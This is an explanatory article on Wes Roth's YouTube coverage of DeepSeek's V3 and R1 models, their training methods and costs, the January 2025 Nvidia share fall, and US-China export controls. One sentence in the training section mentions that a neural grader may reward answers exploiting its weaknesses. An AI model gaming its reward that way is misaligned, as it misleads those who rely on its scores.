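# Wes Roth's coverage of DeepSeek, open-weight models and the US-China AI race

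## Wes Roth's channel and the release of DeepSeek R1

Wes Roth is a US-based YouTuber who publishes news and commentary about artificial intelligence. One of his recurring subjects is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a language model called R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model in mathematics and programming, and it cost far less to use. It was an open-weight model, which means anyone could download its trained parameters, run them and modify them, but DeepSeek did not release its training data. Roth usually calls such models "open source". A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for training AI models, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. Roth recorded a video about it that day, and he continued to cover Chinese models into 2026.

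### The channel

Roth's channel dates from 1 June 2020. According to vidIQ's *Wes Roth YouTube Channel Stats*, it had 232,000 subscribers, 401 videos and 27.5 million views on 22 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. He was uploading about five videos a week, averaging 23 minutes each, for a total of nearly two hours of AI news. By 2026, he had more than 293,000 subscribers, according to the marketing agency ATAK Interactive's *17 AI YouTubers We're Actually Watching Right Now, 2026* (2026). His X account is much smaller, with about 30,600 followers in January 2026, according to the social media tracking firm LunarCrush.

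The older description of Roth's channel covers robots, virtual reality, space, self-driving cars and video games as well as OpenAI and DeepMind. His descriptions of individual videos are narrower. Under *Deepseek R2 and Wan 2.1* (2025), he tells viewers to "get ready for the rollout of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

He links the same videos to a newsletter, Natural 20. *The Best AI Newsletters*, a Natural 20 page last updated in February 2023, gives the newsletter's policy as explaining AI news in simple language, avoiding politics and "outrage clickbait headlines", and taking no side in the "AI good or evil debate". The policy evidently did not apply to YouTube, where the full title of the March 2025 video continues "Open Source DESTROYS *everyone*". Natural 20 also had trouble staying out of politics, at least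 on China. By early 2026, its front page carried a headline about Beijing directing technology firms to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips.

Roth also co-hosts *AI Pod by Wes Roth and Dylan Curious*, a show of long interviews. The two describe it as conversations with experts, researchers and builders in AI, robotics and biotechnology. It had 39 episodes by May 2026, according to Podstatus (2026).

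In his news videos, Roth goes through other people's material on screen. In the one from the day of the crash, which GoTranscript's *AI Turmoil* reproduces in full, he covers posts by the investor Gavin Baker and the Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque, a leaderboard of chatbots, a Reuters story, a research paper from 2022, and an hour-long essay by a former investor on why Nvidia's shares would fall. He reads passages aloud, stopping to explain a term or say whether he believes a claim. He admits to knowing less about chips than about models and asks viewers who know more to correct him. He also jokes about the complaints he gets for overusing the word "shocking". ATAK Interactive's reviewer wrote that he covers AI news "the way a financial analyst covers earnings", though Roth told viewers that day that his was "not an investment channel".

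### DeepSeek and its two models

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in early 2023, and High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng runs the company. According to Investing Unscripted's *Guest Post*, DeepSeek released a programming model in November 2023 but drew wide attention only with V3, in the last days of 2024, and R1, less than a month later. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia made this modified version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market in response to US export controls, which limit the advanced chips that companies may sell to China and some other countries.

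V3 is a general-purpose chat model. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one), so it needs much less computation to run than its size suggests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated it comparable to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report found V3 strongest in mathematics and weaker than both rivals on factual questions in English. When Roth introduced V3 to his viewers, he singled out its mathematics results. He read out accuracy scores of 9% for GPT-4o and almost 40% for V3 on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. He called the comparison fair because neither model works through a problem before answering. The report also put the cost of V3's final training run, the computation that produced the released model, at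 $5.576 million. People were arguing fiercely over that figure a month later.

R1 is a different kind of model, a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024 but kept o1's weights and training method private. DeepSeek published a paper on R1's method and released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. It was still using that licence in late 2025, when Willison (2025) listed its newer model V3.2 as open weight and MIT licensed.

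### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but not yet as a chat assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experiment called R1-Zero. In it, DeepSeek gave the base model problems with checkable answers and a template for giving its reasoning before its answer, but no worked solutions to imitate.

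For each problem the model produced a group of attempts, and simple rules scored every attempt. A correct final answer earned a reward. For mathematics a program compared the answer with the known result, and for code it ran test cases. There was a further reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The training program then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

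Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is the attempt's "advantage". If one attempt in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the parameters to make text like the right attempt more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. To keep training stable, it limits how far an attempt's change in probability can drive a single update and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

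This is reinforcement learning, which trains by reward instead of by example, and the specific method is called group relative policy optimization. The more common method trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should do. Group relative policy optimization saves computing power by using the group's average instead. Guo and colleagues also chose not to use a neural network to grade answers, because they found that in long training runs it may reward answers that exploit its weaknesses.

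During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, although nobody had programmed it to. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison quotes, describes the result as strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans".

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, however. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1 itself the team therefore went through four stages:

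1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as with R1-Zero.
3. They sampled answers from the resulting model, kept good ones, added V3's data on writing and factual questions, and retrained the base model on the mixture.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning on requests of all kinds.

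DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek trained existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on reasoning that R1 had generated. One with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME. Distilling R1 into a model of that size also worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to the smaller model.

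### Scores and price

The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with the September 2024 version of o1, using scores from Guo and colleagues. Except for the contest rating, each figure is the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Test | o1, September 2024 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 74.4 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 94.8 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
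| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77.3 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1843 | 1444 | 2029 |

OpenAI had updated o1 in December 2024, and that version is the fairer comparison. R1 scored slightly higher than the updated o1 on AIME, about the same on MATH-500, and slightly lower on tests of general and scientific knowledge. The gap was wider on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where R1 scored 30.1% and o1 more than 40%. R1 was only a little better than V3 at practical software engineering. Describing R1 as "on par with o1" was therefore fair for mathematics and contest programming but generous for other tasks.

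DeepSeek measured R1's benchmark scores itself, but Roth showed viewers one outside measure, the Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. R1 ranked near the top, just above o1. He pointed out that R1 had far fewer votes, so its rank could still change, and that neither the arena nor the benchmarks settle which model is better for a given use.

The difference in price was much larger than any difference in scores. Another YouTuber, in a video transcribed as GoTranscript's *DeepSeek AI* (2025), gave prices per million tokens. Text sent to the model cost $15 with o1 and $0.55 with R1, and text the model wrote cost $60 with o1 and $2.19 with R1. R1 was therefore about 96% cheaper for both. Roth, reading from different posts, gave 93% at one point and 95% at another.

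He also repeated Baker's remark that R1 can run on a high-end workstation. That is easy to believe of the distilled models, but the full R1 would need heavy compression first. It has as many parameters as V3, which take up about 670 gigabytes of memory at one byte each.

### The market fall of 27 January 2025

The stock market reacted a week after R1's release and about a month after the $5.576 million figure became public. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, taking roughly $600 billion off the company's value. Good Morning America's *Chinese AI company's success sends US tech stocks into spiral* (2025) called it the biggest single-day loss ever for a stock.

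The selling spread well beyond Nvidia. Greg McKenna of Fortune reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025) that the Nasdaq Composite index was down more than 3% in mid-afternoon. Broadcom, which also designs chips, was down over 19%, and the US-listed shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, were down more than 15%. Oracle, one of the main investors in Stargate, a $500 billion American data-centre project announced days earlier, was down about 15%. Constellation Energy fell 20% and Vistra more than 25%. Both are power companies whose shares had soared in 2024 on expected demand from data centres, and both fell by a larger percentage than Nvidia.

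That pattern suggests investors feared that if a small company could match o1 with a few thousand restricted chips, the world might need fewer chips and less electricity than share prices implied. DeepSeek's free app had meanwhile overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store, introducing the company to people who do not read technical papers. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities rejected the investors' reasoning, telling clients that no major American company would build on DeepSeek and that the fall in share prices was a chance to buy.

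Roth opened his video with "The AI apocalypse is here, brought to you by DeepSeek". He correctly reported that Nvidia's shares fell 17% and that the loss was a record, though his figure of "half a trillion dollars" was somewhat low. He also said that the whole of Stargate's promised investment had been "erased in an afternoon", which works only as a comparison of size, since a fall in Nvidia's share price does not cancel data centres. By the end, he had dropped the apocalyptic tone and was telling viewers that AI progress was continuing and "nothing has changed".

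### The record of Roth's coverage

The transcript of that one video is the fullest record of what Roth said about DeepSeek. GoTranscript labels the voice only as "Speaker 1", but the speaker signs off with "My name is Wes Roth". The heading *AI Turmoil* seems to be GoTranscript's own. The page doesn't include the original YouTube title or upload date, so the date is inferred from the opening, where Roth says Nvidia is down 17% "today".

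The transcript appears to be automatically generated, with "expert controls" for export controls and "DeepSeq" for DeepSeek. It also has no quotation marks to separate the posts Roth reads aloud from his own remarks. For example, the claim that the $6 million training run is easy to verify is Baker's, though Roth endorses it more guardedly a little later. Roth says he had already made a video in which he tested DeepSeek's model on his first day with it.

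The record of his later coverage is thinner. The entry for *Deepseek R2 and Wan 2.1* gives only a title, a date (2 March 2025), a length of just under eleven minutes, a short description and some links. These show what he covered and how he advertised it, but not what he argued. A 90-minute podcast episode of 3 July 2025 on self-improving AI, China and DeepSeek (Roth and Curious, 2025) has a published summary of two sentences. Roth's posts on X are in his own words and have exact dates, and several from January 2026 concern Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Most of them relay an announcement in a few lines, and the copies at LunarCrush are missing many of the numbers.

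## January 2025: Roth on DeepSeek's cost, chips and methods

Near the start of the crash-day video, according to GoTranscript's transcript, Roth asks whether DeepSeek really built its models so much more cheaply than American companies or was hiding something. He spends most of the video trying to answer that question. He got the cost roughly right and was level-headed about the Chinese state. He was less careful with the engineering, where he repeated unreliable figures, and he was much more certain about distillation than his evidence justified.

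### The $6 million training run

Roth says training "this model" cost about $6 million. He then reads out Gavin Baker's claim that the figure is easy to verify, and a post by Emad Mostaque, who did his own calculation and concluded that DeepSeek wasn't faking it. Roth decides that the numbers are probably accurate.

They come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 for each:

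$$2.788 \text{ million GPU-hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

Anyone can check whether those GPU-hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

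The main stage of training took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth with 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek didn't need implausibly fast chips to finish in the time it reported. Mostaque also found the efficiency lower than he expected, and thought well-optimized H100s could do the same run for under $2.5 million.

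"Easy to verify" was too strong, because outsiders can confirm the model's size but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, though he accepted the $6 million figure for the sake of argument.

Baker and Roth also attached the figure to the wrong model. It is the cost of V3, and when Roth recorded his video DeepSeek had published nothing about the cost of turning V3 into R1. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found the silence suspicious. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, wrote that DeepSeek had left the number out because it would reveal more chips than the company's story allowed for. Amodei guessed that the extra step had been very cheap. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* supplied the missing figures, again at $2 an hour:

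| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

If these figures are right, Amodei's guess was correct. R1 added about 5% to the cost of V3, and DeepSeek trained it on only 512 chips. The total also rounds to $6 million, so Roth's figure happens to be right for R1.

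Roth is at his best on what the $6 million figure leaves out. He reads Baker's warning that the figure is "literally true" but "deeply misleading", because it excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change one component at a time to see what it contributes. DeepSeek's own report had already included the same warning beside the calculation, in nearly the same words, but many people who quoted the price left it out. Roth then asks whether an equally clever team could start from scratch with $6 million and about 2,000 chips, and leaves the question open.

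The answer is almost certainly no. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and wrote that one of its main inventions had taken a whole team several months. They also rejected the story Roth told earlier in the video that DeepSeek was "almost a side project" using chips left over from a hedge fund's crypto ventures. The hedge fund, High-Flyer, bought its chips for AI, at first to run its trading algorithms, and created DeepSeek to pursue AI with more focus.

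The comparison also depends on what American companies spent. Roth said DeepSeek had replicated OpenAI's most advanced model for "just pennies on the dollar". Amodei replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, V3 cost 11% to 19% as much.

Amodei argued that even a gap of that size was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. Sonnet and GPT-4o were most of a year old, so a new model as good as either should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 weaker by a factor of about two, which makes it "on trend" at roughly an eighth of the cost. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls in the same essay, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. But Patel and colleagues cited the same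 fourfold rate, while crediting DeepSeek as the first to reach this combination of cost and ability.

### Fifty thousand chips and the Chinese state

Roth also reports a less flattering explanation. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had said that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 H100s and couldn't talk about them because of export controls. On this theory, DeepSeek had a huge stock of chips and was pretending to have used only a few. Roth thought that it probably did have many more chips than people realized. He cites Baker's point that an early DeepSeek paper described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, on top of the 2,048 H800s used for V3. (The transcript has "248".)

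Four days later, Patel and colleagues published an estimate that partly supported Wang. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and two chips made for China, the H800 and the H20. They estimated that only about 10,000 were H100s and another 10,000 were H800s. High-Flyer had bought its 10,000 A100s separately in 2021, before any US restrictions. Amodei had repeated the claim of "50,000 H100s" in interviews and corrected it in his essay.

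The type of chip matters because each fell under different export rules. Companies could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and H20s were still legal in January 2025, but H100s had never been. If DeepSeek had any H100s, Amodei wrote, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls. Amodei took his breakdown from SemiAnalysis, so his essay does not independently confirm the estimate.

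All of this is consistent with a $6 million training run. V3's cluster would be about 4% of a 50,000-chip stock, and AI companies routinely own far more chips than any one run needs, using the rest for experiments, serving customers and failed runs. DeepSeek also shares its chips with High-Flyer. Patel and colleagues put the servers' total cost at about $1.6 billion, so Wang was right that DeepSeek was far from poor, but that does not show it lied about the run's cost.

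Neal Khosla, whose father Vinod is a venture capitalist with a large stake in OpenAI, made the strongest accusation in the video. He called DeepSeek a psychological operation by the Chinese Communist Party and "economic warfare", and said it was faking a low cost to justify low prices and drive American companies out of business. Roth mentions the family's investment and says the Chinese state may well be supporting DeepSeek for its own ends, but that the low cost could still be real. He also says people online tend to accept or reject such statements depending on which side the speaker seems to be on.

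That reasoning is sound, but Roth offers no evidence for state support beyond its likelihood. The limited evidence on funding points the other way. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek itself because outside investors weren't interested. But they suspected that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at cost to win customers. That could lend Khosla's view some support, although plenty of start-ups do the same without government help.

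### Where the savings came from

To explain how DeepSeek saved so much, Roth reads a list of four techniques from a post by Jared Friedman, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists three of the same four and adds DeepSeek's joint design of its algorithms, software and hardware use. That joint design mattered a good deal because H800s calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. Friedman's list is good, but there are problems with the numbers and comparisons that came with it.

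Friedman says that DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Using fewer bits saves memory, reduces the amount of data to move and speeds up arithmetic, but it causes rounding errors that can ruin a training run. DeepSeek controlled the errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale and doing the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. But 32 bits is the wrong baseline, since by 2024 AI companies commonly trained with 16. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* gives the more realistic saving, with a chip holding twice as many parameters at 8 bits as at 16. Patel and colleagues wrote that leading American labs had also been training in 8 bits for some time.

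The compressed "key value indices" on Friedman's list are a kind of working memory. A model refers back to every earlier token as it writes a reply, so it stores a key and a value for each one to avoid repeating work. The key is used to determine whether the token is relevant, and the value holds the information to use if it is. This store becomes very large in a long conversation. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, replaces the full keys and values with one short compressed record per token. Roth's figure of 93% is correct, and leaves the store at about a fifteenth of its former size. The benefit comes mainly when people use the model. DeepSeek had introduced the method in V2, in May 2024.

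Ordinary models learn to predict the next token. V3 also learned to predict the one after it, a method called multi-token prediction, which helped it learn more from the same text. After training, DeepSeek can discard the extra part of the model or use it to guess ahead, with the main model checking each guess. In DeepSeek's tests, 85% to 90% of the guesses were right, making V3 about 1.8 times as fast. Friedman's claim that the method "effectively doubles inference speed" is a slight exaggeration. DeepSeek also used multi-token prediction while training R1, to speed up generating the many practice answers that reinforcement learning needs.

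The last technique, mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many small "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them, so V3 uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Without correction, the router tends to overload a few experts. Earlier fixes made the model less accurate, but DeepSeek found a way to balance the load with little loss of accuracy.

Roth rightly says that mixture of experts was not new, but he also repeats Friedman's claim that it breaks a big model into small ones "that can run on consumer grade GPUs". This is a mistake, because the design reduces the computation needed but not the memory. The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, so the computer needs quick access to all 671 billion parameters even though it uses few of them at any moment. Later in the video, Roth reads a more realistic proposal from Mostaque to run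 a compressed R1 on two of Nvidia's Digits desktop machines, each with 128 gigabytes of memory. Together they would have room for about three bits per parameter, which is possible but reduces the model's quality somewhat.

Roth got the claim that DeepSeek trained its models 45 times more efficiently from Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investor whose hour-long essay he recommends to viewers. By the end of the video, Roth is stating it as fact, along with a "50x improvement" in running the models. Emanuel did not explain how he calculated the 45x figure. Willison called the essay excellent in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* and repeated the figure.

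The 45-fold figure doesn't fit known costs. If V3's $5.576 million were a forty-fifth of the usual price, the usual price would be about $250 million, several times what Amodei said Anthropic had spent on Sonnet, a better model by his account. The savings from the four techniques don't multiply to 45 either. Using 8-bit numbers saves a factor of two at most, the compressed memory helps mainly after training, and Roth says GPT-4 already used mixture of experts. A factor of five to ten over American models from the previous year is easier to defend.

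The figure for running the models is no better. Emanuel supported it mainly with DeepSeek's price, but a price 95% lower is a factor of 20, not 50, and a company selling at cost can undercut a profitable one without being more efficient. Roth doesn't mention Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model Google had released a month before R1. It was cheaper than R1, and Patel and colleagues thought it was about as good.

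### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

Roth had fewer doubts about distillation. He said "with near 100% certainty" that Chinese models trained on synthetic data from American ones, and that he would bet money on it. Baker had written that DeepSeek could hardly have trained R1 without unhindered access to GPT-4o and o1. As further evidence, Roth said that on his first day with DeepSeek's model he asked what it was running on and got the reply that it ran on the GPT-4 architecture.

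This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Unless a language model's developer has trained it to give a particular answer about its origin, it gives whichever one its training text makes likely, and by 2024 the web was full of conversations in which a chatbot identified itself as OpenAI's. A model might therefore call itself GPT-4 whether its developer deliberately harvested GPT-4's answers or only crawled the web.

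DeepSeek gives the second explanation. In the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly, but denies deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of that training. DeepSeek says it used its own models for R1's reasoning. R1-Zero wrote the first few thousand examples, which people and V3 then tidied up, and an intermediate version of R1 produced about 600,000 more. Outsiders can't check the denial about V3's base model without the training data.

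One problem with Baker's suspicion about o1 is that the kind of distillation Roth describes depends on the stronger model's written reasoning, which OpenAI hid. Users saw only o1's final answers, so DeepSeek could have copied those but not the reasoning that R1 is known for. Roth also illustrates distillation with STaR, or Self-Taught Reasoner, a method from Stanford and Google in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. DeepSeek reports using a method close to this for R1, and it doesn't require learning from an American model.

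Still, Roth's conclusion may be right even though his test could not establish it. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. Amodei declined to take a position.

The dispute grew in 2026. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs on a large scale. In September three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already told the Americans in July talks that distillation is a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people who knew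 the Chinese developers called it one reason among several. These accusations make Roth's suspicion more believable, but they don't establish how DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024.

Roth pointed out that the United States had export controls on chips but "no such thing" on the outputs of its models. In late 2026 distillation was still not illegal in itself. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models with their outputs, but a company that uses false accounts has already decided to ignore those terms.

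### Emanuel's case against Nvidia

Roth accepted Emanuel's engineering figures too readily, but he was suspicious of Emanuel's motives. In his essay, Emanuel argued for shorting Nvidia, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Roth explained that short sellers often publish their reasons because they profit if readers sell too. He guessed that Emanuel was probably short himself and had "a bit of a conflict of interest", but added that this didn't make him wrong.

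The guess was wrong, by Emanuel's account. In a MarketWatch interview reproduced in SemiWiki's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, he said he had never held a short position in the stock, but hedge funds later paid him $1,000 an hour to explain his views.

DeepSeek was only part of Emanuel's argument. He thought Nvidia's profits were too large to last because its biggest customers, including Google, were designing their own chips, rival chip companies were improving, and AI developers might run short of good training data. If models also became much cheaper to train, he saw little reason for anyone to keep paying Nvidia's prices. Wall Street analysts had hardly considered this. MarketWatch found that even after the crash, 61 of 67 analysts rated Nvidia's shares a buy and none a sell.

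Roth declined to predict Nvidia's share price. He wondered whether this was "the mother of all buying opportunities" or whether the stock would keep falling. He suggested that Nvidia's lead was safer in chips for training models than in chips for running them, where companies such as Groq had fast alternatives. He compared American AI companies to shoppers who stock up the day before everything goes on sale and are annoyed about the money but better off from then on.

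Fortune (2025) had already published the best counter-argument, the Jevons paradox. It is named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that when technology makes a resource go further, people may use more of it in total. Amodei, who called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", expected AI companies to spend every saving on training smarter models. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was overhyped, but they already saw demand for the new models affecting the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

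So far the optimists have been right. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). Cheaper models may not have caused the growth, but they clearly didn't prevent it. Emanuel's warning about customers designing their own chips could still come true, but nearly two years after he gave it, Nvidia's sales showed no sign of it.

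## January 2025: Roth on open models and the race with China

In the same video, according to GoTranscript's transcript, Roth argued that a free Chinese model weakens American influence, that published research helps every lab, that a shortage of chips makes engineers more inventive, and that open-source AI is here to stay. All four arguments are at least partly right. Roth didn't mention that the last is also the main reason safety researchers worry about open-weight models.

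### Influence

Roth saw R1 as a move in an "influence war" over whose technology the world's AI will run on. He said the American plan was to supply friendly countries with everything they needed, from Nvidia's chips and cloud services to closed models like OpenAI's, while limiting exports of AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A free model about as good as America's best upsets that plan, because a country that can download R1 needs American suppliers less. Roth called the contest an "AI race, AI war, if you will" and immediately said he didn't like that term, but a sentence later he referred to a "competitive war".

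People did adopt the Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin noted that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026.

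Both governments also later acted much as Roth had described. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation to Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). A month later the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

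It's less clear that China gains the influence America loses. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, explained why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, recorded in July 2026. A port or railway that China builds ties a country to Chinese trade for decades, but anyone who has downloaded a model can modify it or switch to another. Chips and data centres would keep a country dependent for longer, but China has few to spare. Schneider estimated that the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much AI computing power as China, and expected that ratio to last another five years.

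### Shared research

Roth's second argument is that everyone who publishes research contributes to the whole field. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and DeepSeek published its efficiency methods. DeepSeek had drawn on American work, and Roth expected American companies to use DeepSeek's. He therefore thought the question "who's ahead, U.S. or China?" had no simple answer.

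Amodei agreed that the methods would spread and expected labs in both countries to use DeepSeek's innovations in multi-billion-dollar models. But he thought this made chips more important. If a new method halves the cost of reaching any given level of ability, a lab with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $20 million, and a lab with $100 million can train one that used to cost $200 million. Both labs get better models, but the richer one still has ten times the effective budget.

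The sharing is also lopsided. Chinese labs usually publish papers and weights with their main releases, while the leading American labs keep their best models closed. Graylin argues that this turns Chinese labs into "subsidiary development arms for U.S. players". His example is the American company Cursor, which fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and presented the resulting coding model as its own. Chinese labs can learn from closed American models mainly by distillation.

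The question of who is ahead does have a rough answer at any given time. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models as students and test problems as exam questions, and estimated an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each problem:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves problem } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

On the scale CAISI derived from this, V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given problem. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which developers had less chance to train for.

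### Scarcity and export controls

Roth cites a claim that 13 people working on Llama at Meta each earned more in a year than it cost to train V3. He takes this as proof that "necessity is the mother of invention", and says that limiting people's resources "sparks creativity". The salaries are poor evidence, since V3's training cost excludes what DeepSeek paid its own staff. The H800 is a better example, because DeepSeek had to design its software around the chip's slow data exchange. Engineers with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do this.

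Graylin goes further than Roth. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says that American policy forced DeepSeek to innovate. But Amodei wrote that export controls were "not the main factor". He guessed that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and attributed its success to talented engineers. DeepSeek could also use the chips High-Flyer had bought in 2021. According to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Liang Wenfeng thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and the ability to organize talented people, not money. Labs with plenty of chips also want cheaper training, so scarcity probably explains some of DeepSeek's choices better than it explains why the company was good.

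Roth doesn't say whether the United States should keep its export controls. Two days after the crash, Amodei argued that R1 made them more important, though many people took it as a sign that they had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. American companies would have that many, but China might not. Smugglers might supply tens of thousands, since a country can hide $1 billion of trade, but millions would mean hiding $100 billion, which is much harder. Amodei feared that if China got millions of chips, it would put more of its AI to military use and take the lead. If China didn't get them, the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

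The evidence since then is mixed. China's shortage of chips is real, as Schneider's ratio shows, but it hasn't kept Chinese models far behind. Schneider put the gap at five or six months in July 2026, down from nine to twelve only two months earlier. Graylin described a Chinese food-delivery company that had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Huawei chips, using about 50,000. He judged the model to be a few months behind the American frontier.

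Export controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Graylin was working in China when they took effect, and says officials phoned his friends in the semiconductor business the next day to offer money and customers. When the US later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 in China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy it. Graylin thinks the H200 is probably twice as good as Huawei's chips, but says China wanted to protect the market for its own.

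Amodei's answer, given to ChinaTalk in February 2025, was that China probably would catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. The disagreement therefore depends largely on timing. China's present chip shortage matters most if AI soon becomes powerful enough to decide the balance of power, but the industry that export controls helped create may matter more if that takes decades or never happens. Even Graylin concedes that some controls could buy time in a military conflict.

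### "Shockproof" models

Near the end of the video, Roth calls open-source AI the "one very clear and massive winner" and says he hadn't fully appreciated its potential a year or two earlier. He argues that American leadership can change every four years and a new government might turn against open models, but if the innovations come from China, "there's largely not too much you can do". He concludes that open-source AI is "shockproof".

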